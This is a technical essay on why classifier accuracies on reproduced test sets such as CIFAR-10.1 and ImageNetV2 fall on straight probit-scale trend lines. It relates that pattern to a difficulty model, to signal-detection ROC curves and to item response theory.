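ImageNet's top-5 scores provide a separate check on this. Top-5 accuracy is much higher than ordinary accuracy, so the same networks tested on the same photographs should show a steeper slope, and they do. In ordinary accuracy, the four best networks average 82.7% on the original test set and 72.2% on the new one, and VGG-16 with batch normalization scores 73.4% and 60.8%, which gives a slope of 1.22. In top-5 accuracy, the four best average 96.1% and 90.2%, VGG-16 scores 91.5% and 83.0%, and the slope is 1.57. Tiny pictures or a small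 training set are therefore not needed to explain the steepness of the CIFAR-10 line.

Under top-5 scoring, the probit drop for these networks is between 0.42 and 0.47. It would have stayed at about 0.35 if counting five guesses gave every network the same fixed bonus in skill, so an image's difficulty must depend on how the answer is scored as well as on the picture.

Recht and colleagues say the slopes above 1 show that more accurate models are more robust. This is true in percentage points, but not on the probit scale. The line fitted to the 34 pairs of CIFAR-10 probit accuracies has a slope of 0.96. That would mean very slightly larger drops for more accurate models, but 34 noisy points can't clearly distinguish 0.96 from 1.

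### The rise and fall of the accuracy gap

Model accuracies span a much wider range on ImageNet, which allows a more demanding test. The accuracy gap is a model's original accuracy minus its new accuracy, in percentage points. Under a uniform drop, it equals the area under the bell curve between z − d and z. This strip has constant width d, so its area is largest when it is centered on the curve's peak. The gap should therefore be small for very accurate models, grow as original accuracy falls to a little above 50%, and then shrink for weaker models.

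A drop of 0.35 on the probit scale produces a gap of at most 13.9 points, which occurs when a model's accuracy falls from 56.9% to 43.1%. The measured gaps are also largest at intermediate accuracies. They are between 10 and 11 points for the best networks, mostly between 12 and 13.6 for those with original accuracies of 55% to 75%, and 6.2 for the weakest Fisher-vector model.

The next table compares the gaps with two predictions. One uses the uniform drop of 0.35. The other uses the line new = 0.95 × original − 0.32, fitted by least squares to the probit accuracies of all 67 models.

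| Model | Original (%) | Measured gap | Gap from uniform drop | Gap from fitted probit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 12.3 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.8 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Fisher vectors, largest | 35.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 10.3 |
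| Fisher vectors, middle | 28.3 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 8.9 |
| Fisher vectors, smallest | 21.2 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 7.1 |

A straight line on ordinary axes can't produce this shape, because with a slope above 1, the gap it predicts keeps growing as accuracy falls. That is why the raw ImageNet formula, fitted only to the networks, does so badly on the Fisher-vector models.

On CIFAR-10, only half of the shape is visible. The gap should peak at about 19 points for a model with 59% original accuracy, but the weakest model tested scored 83.3%. Every CIFAR-10 model is therefore on the side where the gap narrows as accuracy rises, so the points look like a steep straight line.

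The ImageNet evidence is also incomplete, because no tested model scored between 35.1% and 56.5% on the original test set. The only models below that range are three Fisher vector models from one family. The team used its own implementation, and its top-5 accuracy was 17 points below the figures published for Fisher vectors in the 2012 competition. The accuracy gap between the original and new test sets clearly shrinks for these three models, but they aren't enough to establish how weak classifiers behave in general.

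### The shrinking drop at the low end

The uniform drop predicts too large a gap for the weakest ImageNet models. Among the 61 networks with original accuracies of at least 69%, the probit drop hardly changes with accuracy, averaging 0.35 in the top, middle and bottom thirds. The other three networks, AlexNet and two versions of SqueezeNet, average 0.32. The Fisher-vector models have drops of 0.32, 0.30 and 0.24.

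Chance can't explain the last of these figures. With 50,000 original and 10,000 new images, the standard error of that model's drop (the typical size of its chance error) is about 0.017, so 0.24 is almost seven standard errors below 0.35.

The difficulty model can account for this if the spread of difficulty grows slightly along with the mean. If the original spread is 1, the fitted line, which has a slope of 0.95, corresponds to a rise of 0.47 in mean difficulty and a new spread of 1.10. The predicted gap for the weakest model then falls from 8.7 points to 7.1, which is still larger than the measured 6.2.

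But the same slope could arise without any change in spread. If the Fisher-vector models had shallower response curves than the networks, a uniform difficulty shift would reduce their accuracy less. Such a difference would not be surprising, since they use fixed, hand-designed features, whereas the networks learn their own. We cannot distinguish the two explanations from the accuracies of three such models.

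### Scatter around the trend

Individual models also deviate from the prediction, mostly by amounts that chance could produce. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, so the 95% interval around a new accuracy extends about one percentage point either way for the best models and two for the weakest. The probit drop has a standard error of about 0.04 for a typical model, and the drops across the 34 models have a standard deviation of 0.04 as well. Both ImageNet test sets have more images, so the standard error for a typical network is smaller, about 0.014, and the drops of the 61 stronger networks have a standard deviation of 0.010.

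The scatter can be smaller than the standard error because all the models were tested on the same images. An unlucky draw of hard photographs lowers every model's accuracy, so the points stay close to a line. For the same reason, averaging over 34 models removes little of the uncertainty in the average drop, and the figure of 0.48 could easily be off by several hundredths. Small choices in assembling the test set can also change the drop by hundredths. Only 8% of the images in CIFAR-10.1 were ships, instead of 10%, and when Recht and colleagues retested the models on a version with equally sized classes, the average drop was 0.46.

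Some departures from the trend are more than noise. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) measured how many points each model in a larger collection lies above or below the ImageNetV2 trend, which they called effective robustness. AlexNet is 0.28 points below their trend line, while a ResNet-50 trained on artificially stylized images is 1.4 points above it. Both distances are small compared with gaps of 12 or 13 points.

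The first large exception was CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from various sources. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), CLIP models lose only 6 points on ImageNetV2. At an original accuracy of 75%, a uniform probit drop of 0.35 predicts a loss of 12 points, and a loss of 6 points corresponds to a probit drop of 0.18. Mania and Sra noted in early 2021 that CLIP was the only model with improved robustness on this test set. Other models trained on more data than ImageNet had improved little, so the amount of training data can't fully explain CLIP's robustness.

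More recent models, as a group, may no longer follow the old trend. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) includes results for 36 models that average 79% on ImageNet's original test set and 72% on ImageNetV2. The probit drop between these averages is about 0.22, smaller than that of any network in the 2019 study. With a drop of 0.35, the ImageNetV2 average would be about 68%. These averages don't show whether all 36 models improved or a few improved a lot.

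CIFAR-10 also has exceptions to the usual linear trend, and they bear on what "difficulty" means. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10, which was possible because ImageNet's labels cover the ten classes. On the reproduced test sets, these networks formed a separate trend, closer to equal accuracy on old and new images but still below it. ImageNet networks further trained on CIFAR-10 returned to the usual line.

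Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that the accuracy loss has two parts. One part comes from training on CIFAR-10, which tunes a model to patterns that are more useful on the original test set than on the new one. The other part remains even for networks that never trained on CIFAR-10, so the new images seem harder for current methods. The difficulty shift of 0.48 on the probit scale therefore reflects both the images and the fact that the classifiers all learned from the same 50,000 training pictures.

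## Why probit axes straighten the trend, and what a straight line proves

The difficulty model predicts a straight line on probit axes, and the published accuracies fall close to one. This supports the difficulty model only if probit axes fit better than ordinary ones and the line would be surprising without normally distributed difficulties. Probit axes do fit better wherever the tested models cover a wide range of accuracy, but many other distributions of difficulty produce an almost equally straight line.

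### How much straighter the trend becomes

Mania and Sra compared three fits on 66 of the 67 ImageNet models, leaving out one of the Fisher-vector models. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that a fit accounts for. The largest residual is the farthest any model lies above or below the fit.

| Fit | R² | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| One line, ordinary axes | 0.988 | 4.4 points |
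| One line, probit axes | 0.998 | 1.0 point |
| Line in two pieces, ordinary axes | 0.997 | not reported |

The models' accuracies differ by as much as 60 points, and almost any rising line accounts for most of that variation, so the residuals are more informative than an R² of 0.988. A residual of 4.4 points is more than a third of the typical accuracy drop on ImageNetV2, while a one-point residual is within the sampling error of a single accuracy.

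The two-piece line changes slope at the sixth least accurate model, with the Fisher vectors, AlexNet and SqueezeNet on one piece and the stronger networks on the other. The two-piece line fits as well as the probit line, but it needs two slopes and a break point, while the probit line needs only a slope and an intercept.

The published accuracies show where a single ordinary line goes wrong. Join the weakest and the strongest ImageNet model with a straight line on each kind of axes, and the two lines predict these new accuracies for four models in between:

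| Model | Original (%) | Measured new (%) | Ordinary line (%) | Probit line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, largest | 35.1 | 24.1 | 27.9 | 25.8 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 47.7 | 44.4 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 | 61.9 | 64.1 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 66.7 |

The ordinary line is too high everywhere because the real trend sags between its ends.

This advantage depends on a handful of weak models. For the 61 ImageNet networks with original accuracies of 69% or more, a uniform probit drop of 0.35 would give a curve within 0.2 points of a straight line on ordinary axes. Those networks scatter around their trend by about 0.4 points, which would hide the bend. The trend for the 2019 CIFAR-10 models, whose accuracies run from 83% to 98%, should depart from a straight line on ordinary axes by at most 0.9 points, about one standard error of an accuracy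 measured on 2,000 images.

*Accuracy on the Line* supplied a much wider range. The study trained more than 3,000 models, including logistic regression, nearest neighbors and random forests, which are far weaker than modern networks on photographs. It also included networks trained on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. All of its R² values refer to probit axes:

| Original test set | New test set | Models | R² |
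|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second reproduction with other annotators | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
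| Satellite photographs | Later years, worst region of the world | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Longer training, more training data or different settings moved a model along the line rather than off it. The study found the trends "substantially more precise" on probit or logit axes than on ordinary ones.

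Some dataset shifts produced no linear trend. When the researchers added random pixel noise to the CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44. In a collection of tumor slides, models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new one. The probit transform can straighten a curved trend, but it can't remove this scatter, because two models with the same original accuracy and different new accuracies stay apart however far one stretches the axes.

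### Why a trend between accuracies has to bend

A classifier that gets every image right has 100% accuracy on both test sets, and one that gets every image wrong has 0% on both. If the trend extends to these extremes, it runs from the bottom left corner of the plot to the top right. The only straight line between those corners is the diagonal, on which no model loses any accuracy. So if accuracy drops for models in between, the trend must curve below the diagonal.

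A straight line fitted to part of the sagging curve fails somewhere outside that part. If its slope is above 1 and it stays below the diagonal, it predicts negative accuracies for weak models, as the CIFAR-10 formula does. If its slope is below 1, it either goes negative too or crosses the diagonal, which would mean that weak models score higher on the harder test set than on the easier one. The one exception is a line through the bottom left corner, which would mean that every model loses the same fraction of its accuracy.

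Because the probit scale has no endpoints, every line with a positive slope approaches 0% accuracy on both axes at one end and 100% at the other. A line with a slope other than 1 also crosses the diagonal, but often far outside the range of real data. The line fitted to all 67 ImageNet models, with slope 0.95 and intercept −0.32, crosses it at an accuracy below one in a billion.

The limits of 0% and 100% are a simplification, because a classifier that guesses among ten classes gets about 10% right on either test set. *Accuracy on the Line* uses guessing to construct classifiers that depart from the trend. Suppose a classifier answers a random half of the CIFAR-10 images exactly as ResNet-110 would and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is halfway between 10% and ResNet-110's, or 51.8% on the original test set and 47.6% on the new one. A uniform probit drop of 0.48 would take a model from 51.8%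 to 33%, so the half-guessing classifier lies more than 14 points above the trend.

If we vary the share of guesses, the resulting classifiers form a straight line on ordinary axes and a curve on probit axes. They violate the difficulty model's assumption that all classifiers share a response curve, because a classifier that guesses half the time has at most a 55% chance of being right on even the easiest image. Nobody would build such a classifier for use, but it shows that the probit line is a regularity among the classifiers people train, not a mathematical necessity. The study conjectures that every model trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10's training images lies within one point of a fixed probit line on CIFAR-10.1.

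### Probit against logit

The logit transform also removes the limits on accuracy. It takes the natural logarithm of the odds of being right, ln(a/(1 − a)) for an accuracy a. Like the probit transform, it sends 50% to zero, 0% to minus infinity and 100% to plus infinity.

Between about 20% and 80%, logit values are close to 1.6 times probit values, so a straight line on one scale is nearly straight on the other. The ratio rises to 1.7 at 90%, 1.9 at 98% and 2.2 at 99.9%, because the logit scale stretches the extremes more. The logit line through the weakest and strongest ImageNet models predicts 43.3% for AlexNet and 61.5% for VGG-19. This line stays within 1.1 percentage points of the probit line for all four models in the earlier table.

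Test theorists and psychologists also had trouble telling logistic from normal distributions decades ago. In *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, Swets (1986) plotted curves from logistic distributions on normal axes and found that they bowed only slightly. He concluded that telling the two forms apart would require exceptionally reliable data from many observations. The forms diverge near the edges of the plot, which matters in weather forecasting because forecasters routinely distinguish a 2% chance of rain from a 5% chance.

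Even so, the choice of scale affects which models seem to suffer most from the dataset shift. The published CIFAR-10 accuracies give these drops:

| Model | Original (%) | Drop (points) | Probit drop | Logit drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 2.9 | 0.45 | 1.06 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 6.2 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 8.3 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 11.0 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
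| Random features, smallest | 83.3 | 15.4 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

In percentage points, the better models lose less accuracy. On the probit scale all five lose about the same amount, and on the logit scale the better models lose more. PyramidNet's odds of being right shrink by a factor of 2.9, compared with 2.4 for the smallest random-features model. All three descriptions are correct, so anyone who claims that better models are more robust, or that all models are equally robust, should say which scale they are using.

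One way to tell probit from logit would be to test very accurate models. If every model dropped by the same amount on the probit scale, and a model at 90% fell to 78.9%, then a model at 99.9% would fall to 99.5%, and its error rate would grow by a factor of 4.5. If the drop were uniform on the logit scale instead, with the same fall from 90% to 78.9%, the model at 99.9% would fall to 99.8%, and its error rate would grow by a factor of 2.4. For PyramidNet, which starts at 98.4%, the predictions are 95.2% with probit and 96.2% with logit. Its measured accuracy after the shift is 95.5%, with a 95% interval of 94.5% to 96.4%, which includes both predictions.

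High accuracies have another drawback, which is that the probit transform magnifies sampling error there. The table gives the standard error of an accuracy measured on 2,000 images:

| True accuracy | Standard error (points) | Standard error (probit units) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 98% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 99.9% | 0.07 | 0.21 |

As accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, its sampling error shrinks in percentage points but grows in probit units. A model with 99.9% accuracy makes two mistakes on average in 2,000 images, but about one time in seven it would make none, and its measured accuracy of 100% would be at infinity on the probit scale. An ordinary least-squares fit on probit axes treats all points as equally reliable, so it gives the noisiest ones too much influence. This hardly matters for the 2019 data, which stop at 98.4%, but it would matter for a benchmark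 that models have nearly solved.

Weak ImageNet models would make a better test, because guessing among 1,000 classes gives only 0.1% accuracy, which leaves a wide range of low scores to measure. If the probit drop were a uniform 0.35, models with original accuracies of 5%, 50% and 83% would score 2.3%, 36.3% and 72.7% on the new test set. A straight line on logit axes through the lowest and highest models would predict 33.7% for the middle one. That is 2.6 points too low, more than five times the standard error on 10,000 images. Networks trained on a small part of ImageNet could supply the low scores, provided their response curves have the same shape as those of good networks.

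### What the line implies about difficulty

Whichever transform fits better, the shape of the trend does not establish the shape of the difficulty distribution. In particular, a straight line on probit axes does not show that difficulties follow a bell curve.

Recall that a classifier is right when an image's difficulty plus random response noise falls below the classifier's skill. Call this sum the effective difficulty. Let F₁(s) be the share of the original test set with effective difficulty below s, and F₂(s) the same share for the new test set. A classifier with skill s then has

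original accuracy = F₁(s)

new accuracy = F₂(s)

As s increases, the pair of accuracies traces out the trend.

We can relabel the difficulty scale by replacing every effective difficulty and every skill with a new number, in any way that preserves their order. Every difficulty that was below a classifier's skill is still below it, so each classifier keeps both of its accuracies. The trend therefore stays the same, although the distributions of difficulty may look completely different.

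For example, suppose effective difficulty is normal with standard deviation 1 on both test sets, and its mean is 0 on the original and 0.35 on the new one. A classifier with skill 1 scores 84.1% on the original and 74.2% on the new one. If we replace every difficulty and skill value x with eˣ, difficulties are always positive, with most images bunched at the low end and a long tail of very hard ones. The classifier's skill becomes 2.72, and its accuracies stay the same. But the shift between test sets now multiplies difficulties by 1.42 instead of adding a constant, so hard images gain more difficulty than easy ones. A difficulty shift is therefore uniform only on a particular scale, and we can't determine which scale is right from accuracies alone.

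A straight probit line implies that some scale exists on which effective difficulty is normally distributed on both test sets, but nothing more specific about the shapes of the two distributions. To see why, suppose the trend is z₂ = uz₁ + v, where z₁ and z₂ are a model's probit accuracies on the original and new test sets. We can label each level of difficulty with the original probit accuracy of a model whose skill is at that level. Effective difficulty on the original test set is then normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which holds by construction for any test set. Because the trend is straight, the same labels also make effective difficulty normal on the new test set, with mean −v/u and standard deviation 1/u. For the fitted ImageNet line, these are 0.34 and 1.05.

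We also can't tell from the line how much of the effective difficulty comes from the images and how much from response noise, as the derivation of the model showed.

A uniform shift on some unspecified scale is an even weaker claim, because almost any trend allows it. On ImageNet, a model at 83% falls to about 72%, one at 72% falls to about 59%, and one at 59% falls to about 46%. If we label these four accuracies 0, −1, −2 and −3, continue the labels in both directions, and fill in the gaps consistently, every model drops by exactly one unit. The same construction works for any smooth curve that rises from corner to corner and stays below the diagonal. The probit result is more meaningful because Recht and colleagues used a standard scale instead of designing one for their data, and the same scale then also worked for satellite photographs and artificial fog.

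In contrast, the slope of the trend on ordinary axes means the same thing under every relabelling. If we rank the original images by effective difficulty, the local slope at an original accuracy of 90% is the frequency of images at the 90th percentile of difficulty in the new test set, divided by their frequency in the original. With a uniform probit drop of 0.35, that slope is 1.47, so such images are 47% more common in the new test set. At the 30th percentile, the slope is 0.78, so those images are 22% less common.

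### The same curve in signal detection

These results also apply beyond classifiers. In the 1950s, engineers and psychologists used the same mathematics to describe how well an observer can pick out a radar signal from noise, and they have used it ever since.

A radiologist examines brain scans, some with a lesion and some without. Each scan contains some evidence for a lesion, and the radiologist reports a lesion whenever that evidence exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the radiologist catches more lesions but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of lesions caught against the share of healthy scans wrongly flagged as the threshold moves.

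The accuracy trend has the same structure, with the original test images in place of the healthy scans, the new images in place of the scans with lesions, and skill in place of the threshold. In both cases, one cut point moves across two distributions, and the plot shows how much of each lies on one side of it. If both distributions are normal, the ROC curve is a straight line on probit axes, and statisticians call the model binormal. According to the manual for the statistics package Stata, the line's slope is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and its intercept is the difference in means divided by one of the standard deviations. The difficulty model has the same formulas, with √(σ² + 1) as the standard deviation of effective difficulty, except that the sign of the difference in means is reversed because a classifier succeeds below the cut point and a radiologist flags scans above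 it.

An ROC curve usually describes a single observer who moves a threshold, while each point on the accuracy trend is a different classifier. Explaining the trend in the same way therefore requires the extra assumption that all the classifiers share the same pair of distributions.

Straight probit lines are very common in this older literature. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected curves from experimental psychology and from practical fields such as medicine. The slopes were 0.71 to 0.89 for people detecting faint flashes of light, 0.97 for about 17,000 rain forecasts for Chicago, and 0.61 for radiologists looking for brain lesions on CT scans. Pigeons trained to peck at one color of light and document search systems also produced nearly straight lines. Almost all of the slopes were between 0.5 and 1.5. Swets knew of no data that supported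 another form, although he compared the forms by eye, not with a statistical test.

Swets pointed out that any order-preserving change to the evidence scale leaves the ROC curve unchanged. The binormal model is therefore an assumption about the observable curve, not about the distributions behind it, which we usually can't observe. Swets did not conclude that pigeons, forecasters and document searches all depend on normally distributed evidence, which would be a strange coincidence.

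Hanley (1988), in *The Robustness of the "Binormal" Assumptions Used in Fitting ROC Curves*, argued that the binormal fit is close enough for practical use even when the true curve comes from another family, such as a power law or gamma distributions. Chance variation in which cases enter a study usually hides the misfit.

In *The Use of the 'Binormal' Model for Parametric ROC Analysis* (1996), Hanley later tested this more directly, starting with pairs of distributions that look nothing like bell curves. In some pairs, one distribution is flat and the other is a polynomial that he chose without regard to normality. When he transformed the scale to make the flat distribution normal, its partner also looked "remarkably Gaussian". He judged this by eye, arguing that real samples rarely exceed a few hundred cases, too few to reveal a finer discrepancy.

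After the stretching, the second density equals a bell curve multiplied by the ratio of the two original densities. A bell curve is the exponential of a quadratic, so multiplying it by the exponential of another quadratic usually gives another bell curve. The second density will therefore usually be close to a bell curve if the logarithm of the ratio is roughly linear or quadratic over the range that matters, as it is for most smooth, gradual changes. A test set should therefore produce a near-straight probit line whenever it contains steadily more of the harder images and fewer of the easier ones.

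The ImageNet data illustrate how little the bell curve itself matters. Suppose effective difficulty follows an exponential distribution, in which the easiest images are the most common and harder ones are steadily rarer, and suppose the new test set multiplies all difficulties by 1.41, a factor chosen to fit the data. Each model's new error rate is then its original rate raised to the power 0.71. The table compares this with a uniform probit drop, which also has only one adjustable number.

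| Model | Measured new (%) | Uniform probit drop of 0.35 (%) | Exponential difficulties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| AlexNet | 44.0 | 42.6 | 44.6 |
| Fisher vectors, largest | 24.1 | 23.2 | 26.4 |
| Fisher vectors, smallest | 15.0 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

Neither normal nor exponential difficulties give a clearly better model. On probit axes, the trend from exponential difficulties stays within about 0.3 points of a straight line from 21% to 83% original accuracy, so the ImageNet results could not show if the difficulties were exponential rather than normal. The exponential model fits CIFAR-10 less well. With a power of 0.70, which suits the middle of the range, it predicts 71.4% accuracy for the smallest random-features model, 3.5 points too high.

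The binormal model is also robust only within limits. Walsh (1997), in *Limitations to the Robustness of Binormal ROC Curves*, examined how a misspecified model and the location of the decision thresholds affect bias and precision. In the accuracy trend, the models' skills correspond to the thresholds, and none of the 2019 ImageNet models has an accuracy between 35% and 56%.

### Explanations without normal difficulties

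Mania and Sra suggest that the excellent probit fit may be partly accidental. To apply their limit on how far models can fall from a line, they compared how often 274,560 patterns of right and wrong answers occurred on the original and new ImageNet test sets. For about 95% of the patterns, the new frequency was between the original minus half a percentage point and 1.25 times the original plus half a percentage point.

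They used these figures to calculate the lowest new accuracies the theory allows, and the resulting curve closely followed the fitted probit curve. They write that the probit fit "might be a fortuitous consequence of the models saturating our bounds". They expect good two-piece lines to be more common than good probit lines, and note that two-piece lines also fit fairly well on ImageNet-A, a collection of especially hard images. Their account explains why the trend can't bend much, but not why the models should lie near the edge of the permitted region. A uniform difficulty shift, by contrast, predicts both the direction and the size of the bend.

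*Accuracy on the Line* derives a probit line without assigning difficulties to examples. Its theory models images as two normally distributed clouds and classifiers as flat boundaries between them. A classifier's accuracy depends on how well its boundary lines up with the direction from one cloud's center to the other's, and this alignment corresponds to skill in a difficulty model. Two equally well-aligned boundaries can tilt in different directions and misclassify different images, so the line doesn't require classifiers to share an order of difficulty. In simulations, nearest-neighbor classifiers, whose boundaries are not flat, followed the same line.

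This theory also predicts a line when the dataset shift makes the clouds larger or smaller without changing their shape, and a poorer fit when the shape changes. Real images vary much more in some directions, such as overall brightness, than in others. Adding equal noise in every direction, as in the pixel noise test where R² was only 0.44, therefore changes the cloud's shape. When the researchers added noise that varied in the same directions and proportions as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. Both kinds of noise make images harder to classify, and the difficulty model does not explain why one produces a much straighter line than the other.

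## The parallel with item response theory

Psychologists used the difficulty model's response curve to analyze exams decades before anyone built an image classifier. Exams raise a similar problem. If a pupil scores 70% on one arithmetic test and 60% on the next, she may have gotten worse at arithmetic or the second test may have been harder, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone. Item response theory addresses this by modeling each answer in terms of the person's ability and the difficulty of the question, which test theorists call an item.

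### Response curves for exam questions

*A Theory of Test Scores* (Lord, 1952) is one of the early full accounts of item response theory. Frederic Lord worked at the Educational Testing Service, an American organization that produces standardized exams. He objected to measuring ability by the number of right answers, because that number depends on which questions are in the test. Two tests of the same ability, given to the same people, can produce scores skewed in opposite directions, so that the group looks mostly incompetent on one and mostly gifted on the other. He wanted a measure that would stay the same when the questions changed.

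Lord assumed that the chance of a right answer rises with ability along a normal ogive, which is another name for the S-shaped curve Φ. In modern notation, a person with ability θ (theta) gets an item right with probability

Φ(a(θ − b))

The item's difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Its discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. Lord cited several earlier users of this curve, and the textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* traces the theory to a 1943 paper by D. N. Lawley.

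Most later work replaces Φ with the similar logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is easier to compute with. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. Allan Birnbaum developed fuller versions in his chapters of *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, a 1968 textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick. The usual names count the parameters that describe each item:

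one-parameter (Rasch) model: σ(θ − b)

two-parameter model: σ(a(θ − b))

three-parameter model: c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The new parameter c is the guessing floor, the chance that someone with very low ability still answers correctly. On a question with four options, it might be 25%. The table shows how the curves differ for people whose ability is slightly below or above an item's difficulty.

| Curve | Ability one unit below b | Ability equal to b | Ability one unit above b |
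|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ogive, a = 1 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| One-parameter logistic | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Two-parameter logistic, a = 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Three-parameter logistic, a = 2, c = 0.25 | 34% | 62.5% | 91% |

With a floor, b marks the point halfway between the floor and 100%.

### Classifiers as test-takers

The vocabulary of exams translates directly into that of image classification:

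| Exams | Image classification |
|---|---|
| Test-taker | Model |
| Item | Image |
| Ability θ | Skill s |
| Item difficulty b | Difficulty τ |
| Test form | Test set |
| Equating two forms | Fitting the trend line |

In 2019, Recht and colleagues used the response curve Φ(s − τ), which is Lord's normal ogive with a discrimination of 1 for every image and no guessing floor. They also assumed that difficulty is normally distributed within a test set. Lawley had already worked with this combination in the 1940s, when, according to Lord, he treated the special case in which item difficulties are normally distributed, all items correlate equally with one another and nobody can guess the answer. Equal correlations amount to equal discrimination, so the difficulty model for a single test set is about as old as item response theory.

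In item response theory, each question has its own discrimination, meaning the steepness of its curve, while the earlier extension of the difficulty model gave each classifier its own steepness. The distinction disappears when all the curves are equally steep. Classifiers that differ in steepness scatter around the line. If the images differ in discrimination instead, every classifier still faces the same mixture of images, so the points stay on a single curve, but the curve is no longer straight.

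Suppose half the images have a discrimination of 0.5 and half have 2, difficulties in each half have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a new test set raises every difficulty by 0.5. Accuracy on the probit scale then drops by 0.33 for a classifier at 50% original accuracy, 0.30 for one at 83% and 0.20 for one at 98%. The drop shrinks because the best classifiers make most of their mistakes on images with low discrimination, where a small rise in difficulty has little effect. The published CIFAR-10 accuracies also range from 83% to 98%, but their drop does not shrink like this. Either discrimination varies less among CIFAR-10 images than in this example, or something else offsets its effect.

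### Equating two forms of an exam

Large exams come in several forms, so that people who sit them later can't learn the questions from those who sat them earlier. The forms are never equally hard, so the organizers work out which score on one form corresponds to which score on another, a process called equating.

One way to do this uses what test theorists call a true score, which *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (Cardoso, Santos and colleagues, 2025) defines as the sum of a person's chances of success over all the items. For example, one form might have three items of difficulty −1, 0 and 1, and another might have three of difficulty −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. On the normal ogive with a discrimination of 1, someone with ability 1 has a true score of 2.32 out of 3 on the first form and 1.93 on the second, so these two scores are equivalent. Repeating this for every level of ability gives a complete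 conversion table.

The trend line is a conversion table of this kind. It equates 93.5% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set with about 85% on CIFAR-10.1. Examiners use the conversion to avoid penalizing people who took the harder form. Recht and colleagues tried to make CIFAR-10.1 exactly as hard as the original test set, and the conversion measures how much harder it turned out to be.

Equating also requires that the same table work for every group of test-takers. The 2019 networks meet this condition well, but CLIP loses only about half as much accuracy on ImageNetV2 as the table predicts. An examiner who saw this would suspect that the two forms measure slightly different abilities.

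### Thurstone's mirror image

An even older method resembles the trend line more closely, with the roles of people and questions reversed. In *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests*, Thurstone (1925) wanted to place children of different ages on one scale of ability. He used Cyril Burt's results for 3,000 London schoolchildren on the Binet intelligence test, a series of short questions arranged by difficulty.

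Thurstone assumed that ability is normally distributed within each age group, and that a child passes a question if her ability is above the question's position on the scale. The pass rate then determines how far the question lies from the group's average. For example, 39.1% of the seven-year-olds passed question 40, so it lies 0.28 standard deviations above their average. Among the eight-year-olds, 68.2% passed it, so it lies 0.47 standard deviations below their average.

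Let M₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of ability in the younger group, and M₂ and σ₂ those in the older one. If a question lies X₁ standard deviations from the first mean and X₂ from the second, both must lead to the same point on the scale:

M₁ + X₁σ₁ = M₂ + X₂σ₂

Solving for X₂ gives

X₂ = (σ₁/σ₂)X₁ + (M₁ − M₂)/σ₂

This is a straight line through all the questions that the two groups have in common. It has the same form as the difficulty model's line, whose slope is also a ratio of two spreads and whose intercept is also a difference in means divided by a spread. In Thurstone's plot, each point is a question and the axes are two groups of children. In the plot of Recht and colleagues, each point is a classifier and the axes are two groups of images. Every question is easier for the older children by roughly the same amount, much as every classifier scores lower on harder images.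 Thurstone also couldn't place a question on the probit scale if everyone in a group passed it or everyone failed it.

He tested his assumption by checking whether the plots were straight. For each pair of neighboring age groups, the correlation between the two sets of positions was above 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a correlation of 0.97 corresponds to an R² of 0.94, which is lower than the R² for the ImageNet models even on ordinary axes.

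Thurstone's design was also stronger because it used a chain of age groups from 3 to 14. A straight plot for two groups shows only that one scale makes ability normal in both. If every plot in the chain is straight, the same scale makes ability normal at all of these ages. The image benchmarks allow a similar argument. *Accuracy on the Line* found nearly straight lines on probit axes between the original CIFAR-10 test set and each of CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and the foggy images. If each classifier has a single skill level, one scale makes difficulty close to normal in all five collections.

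### What individual answers add

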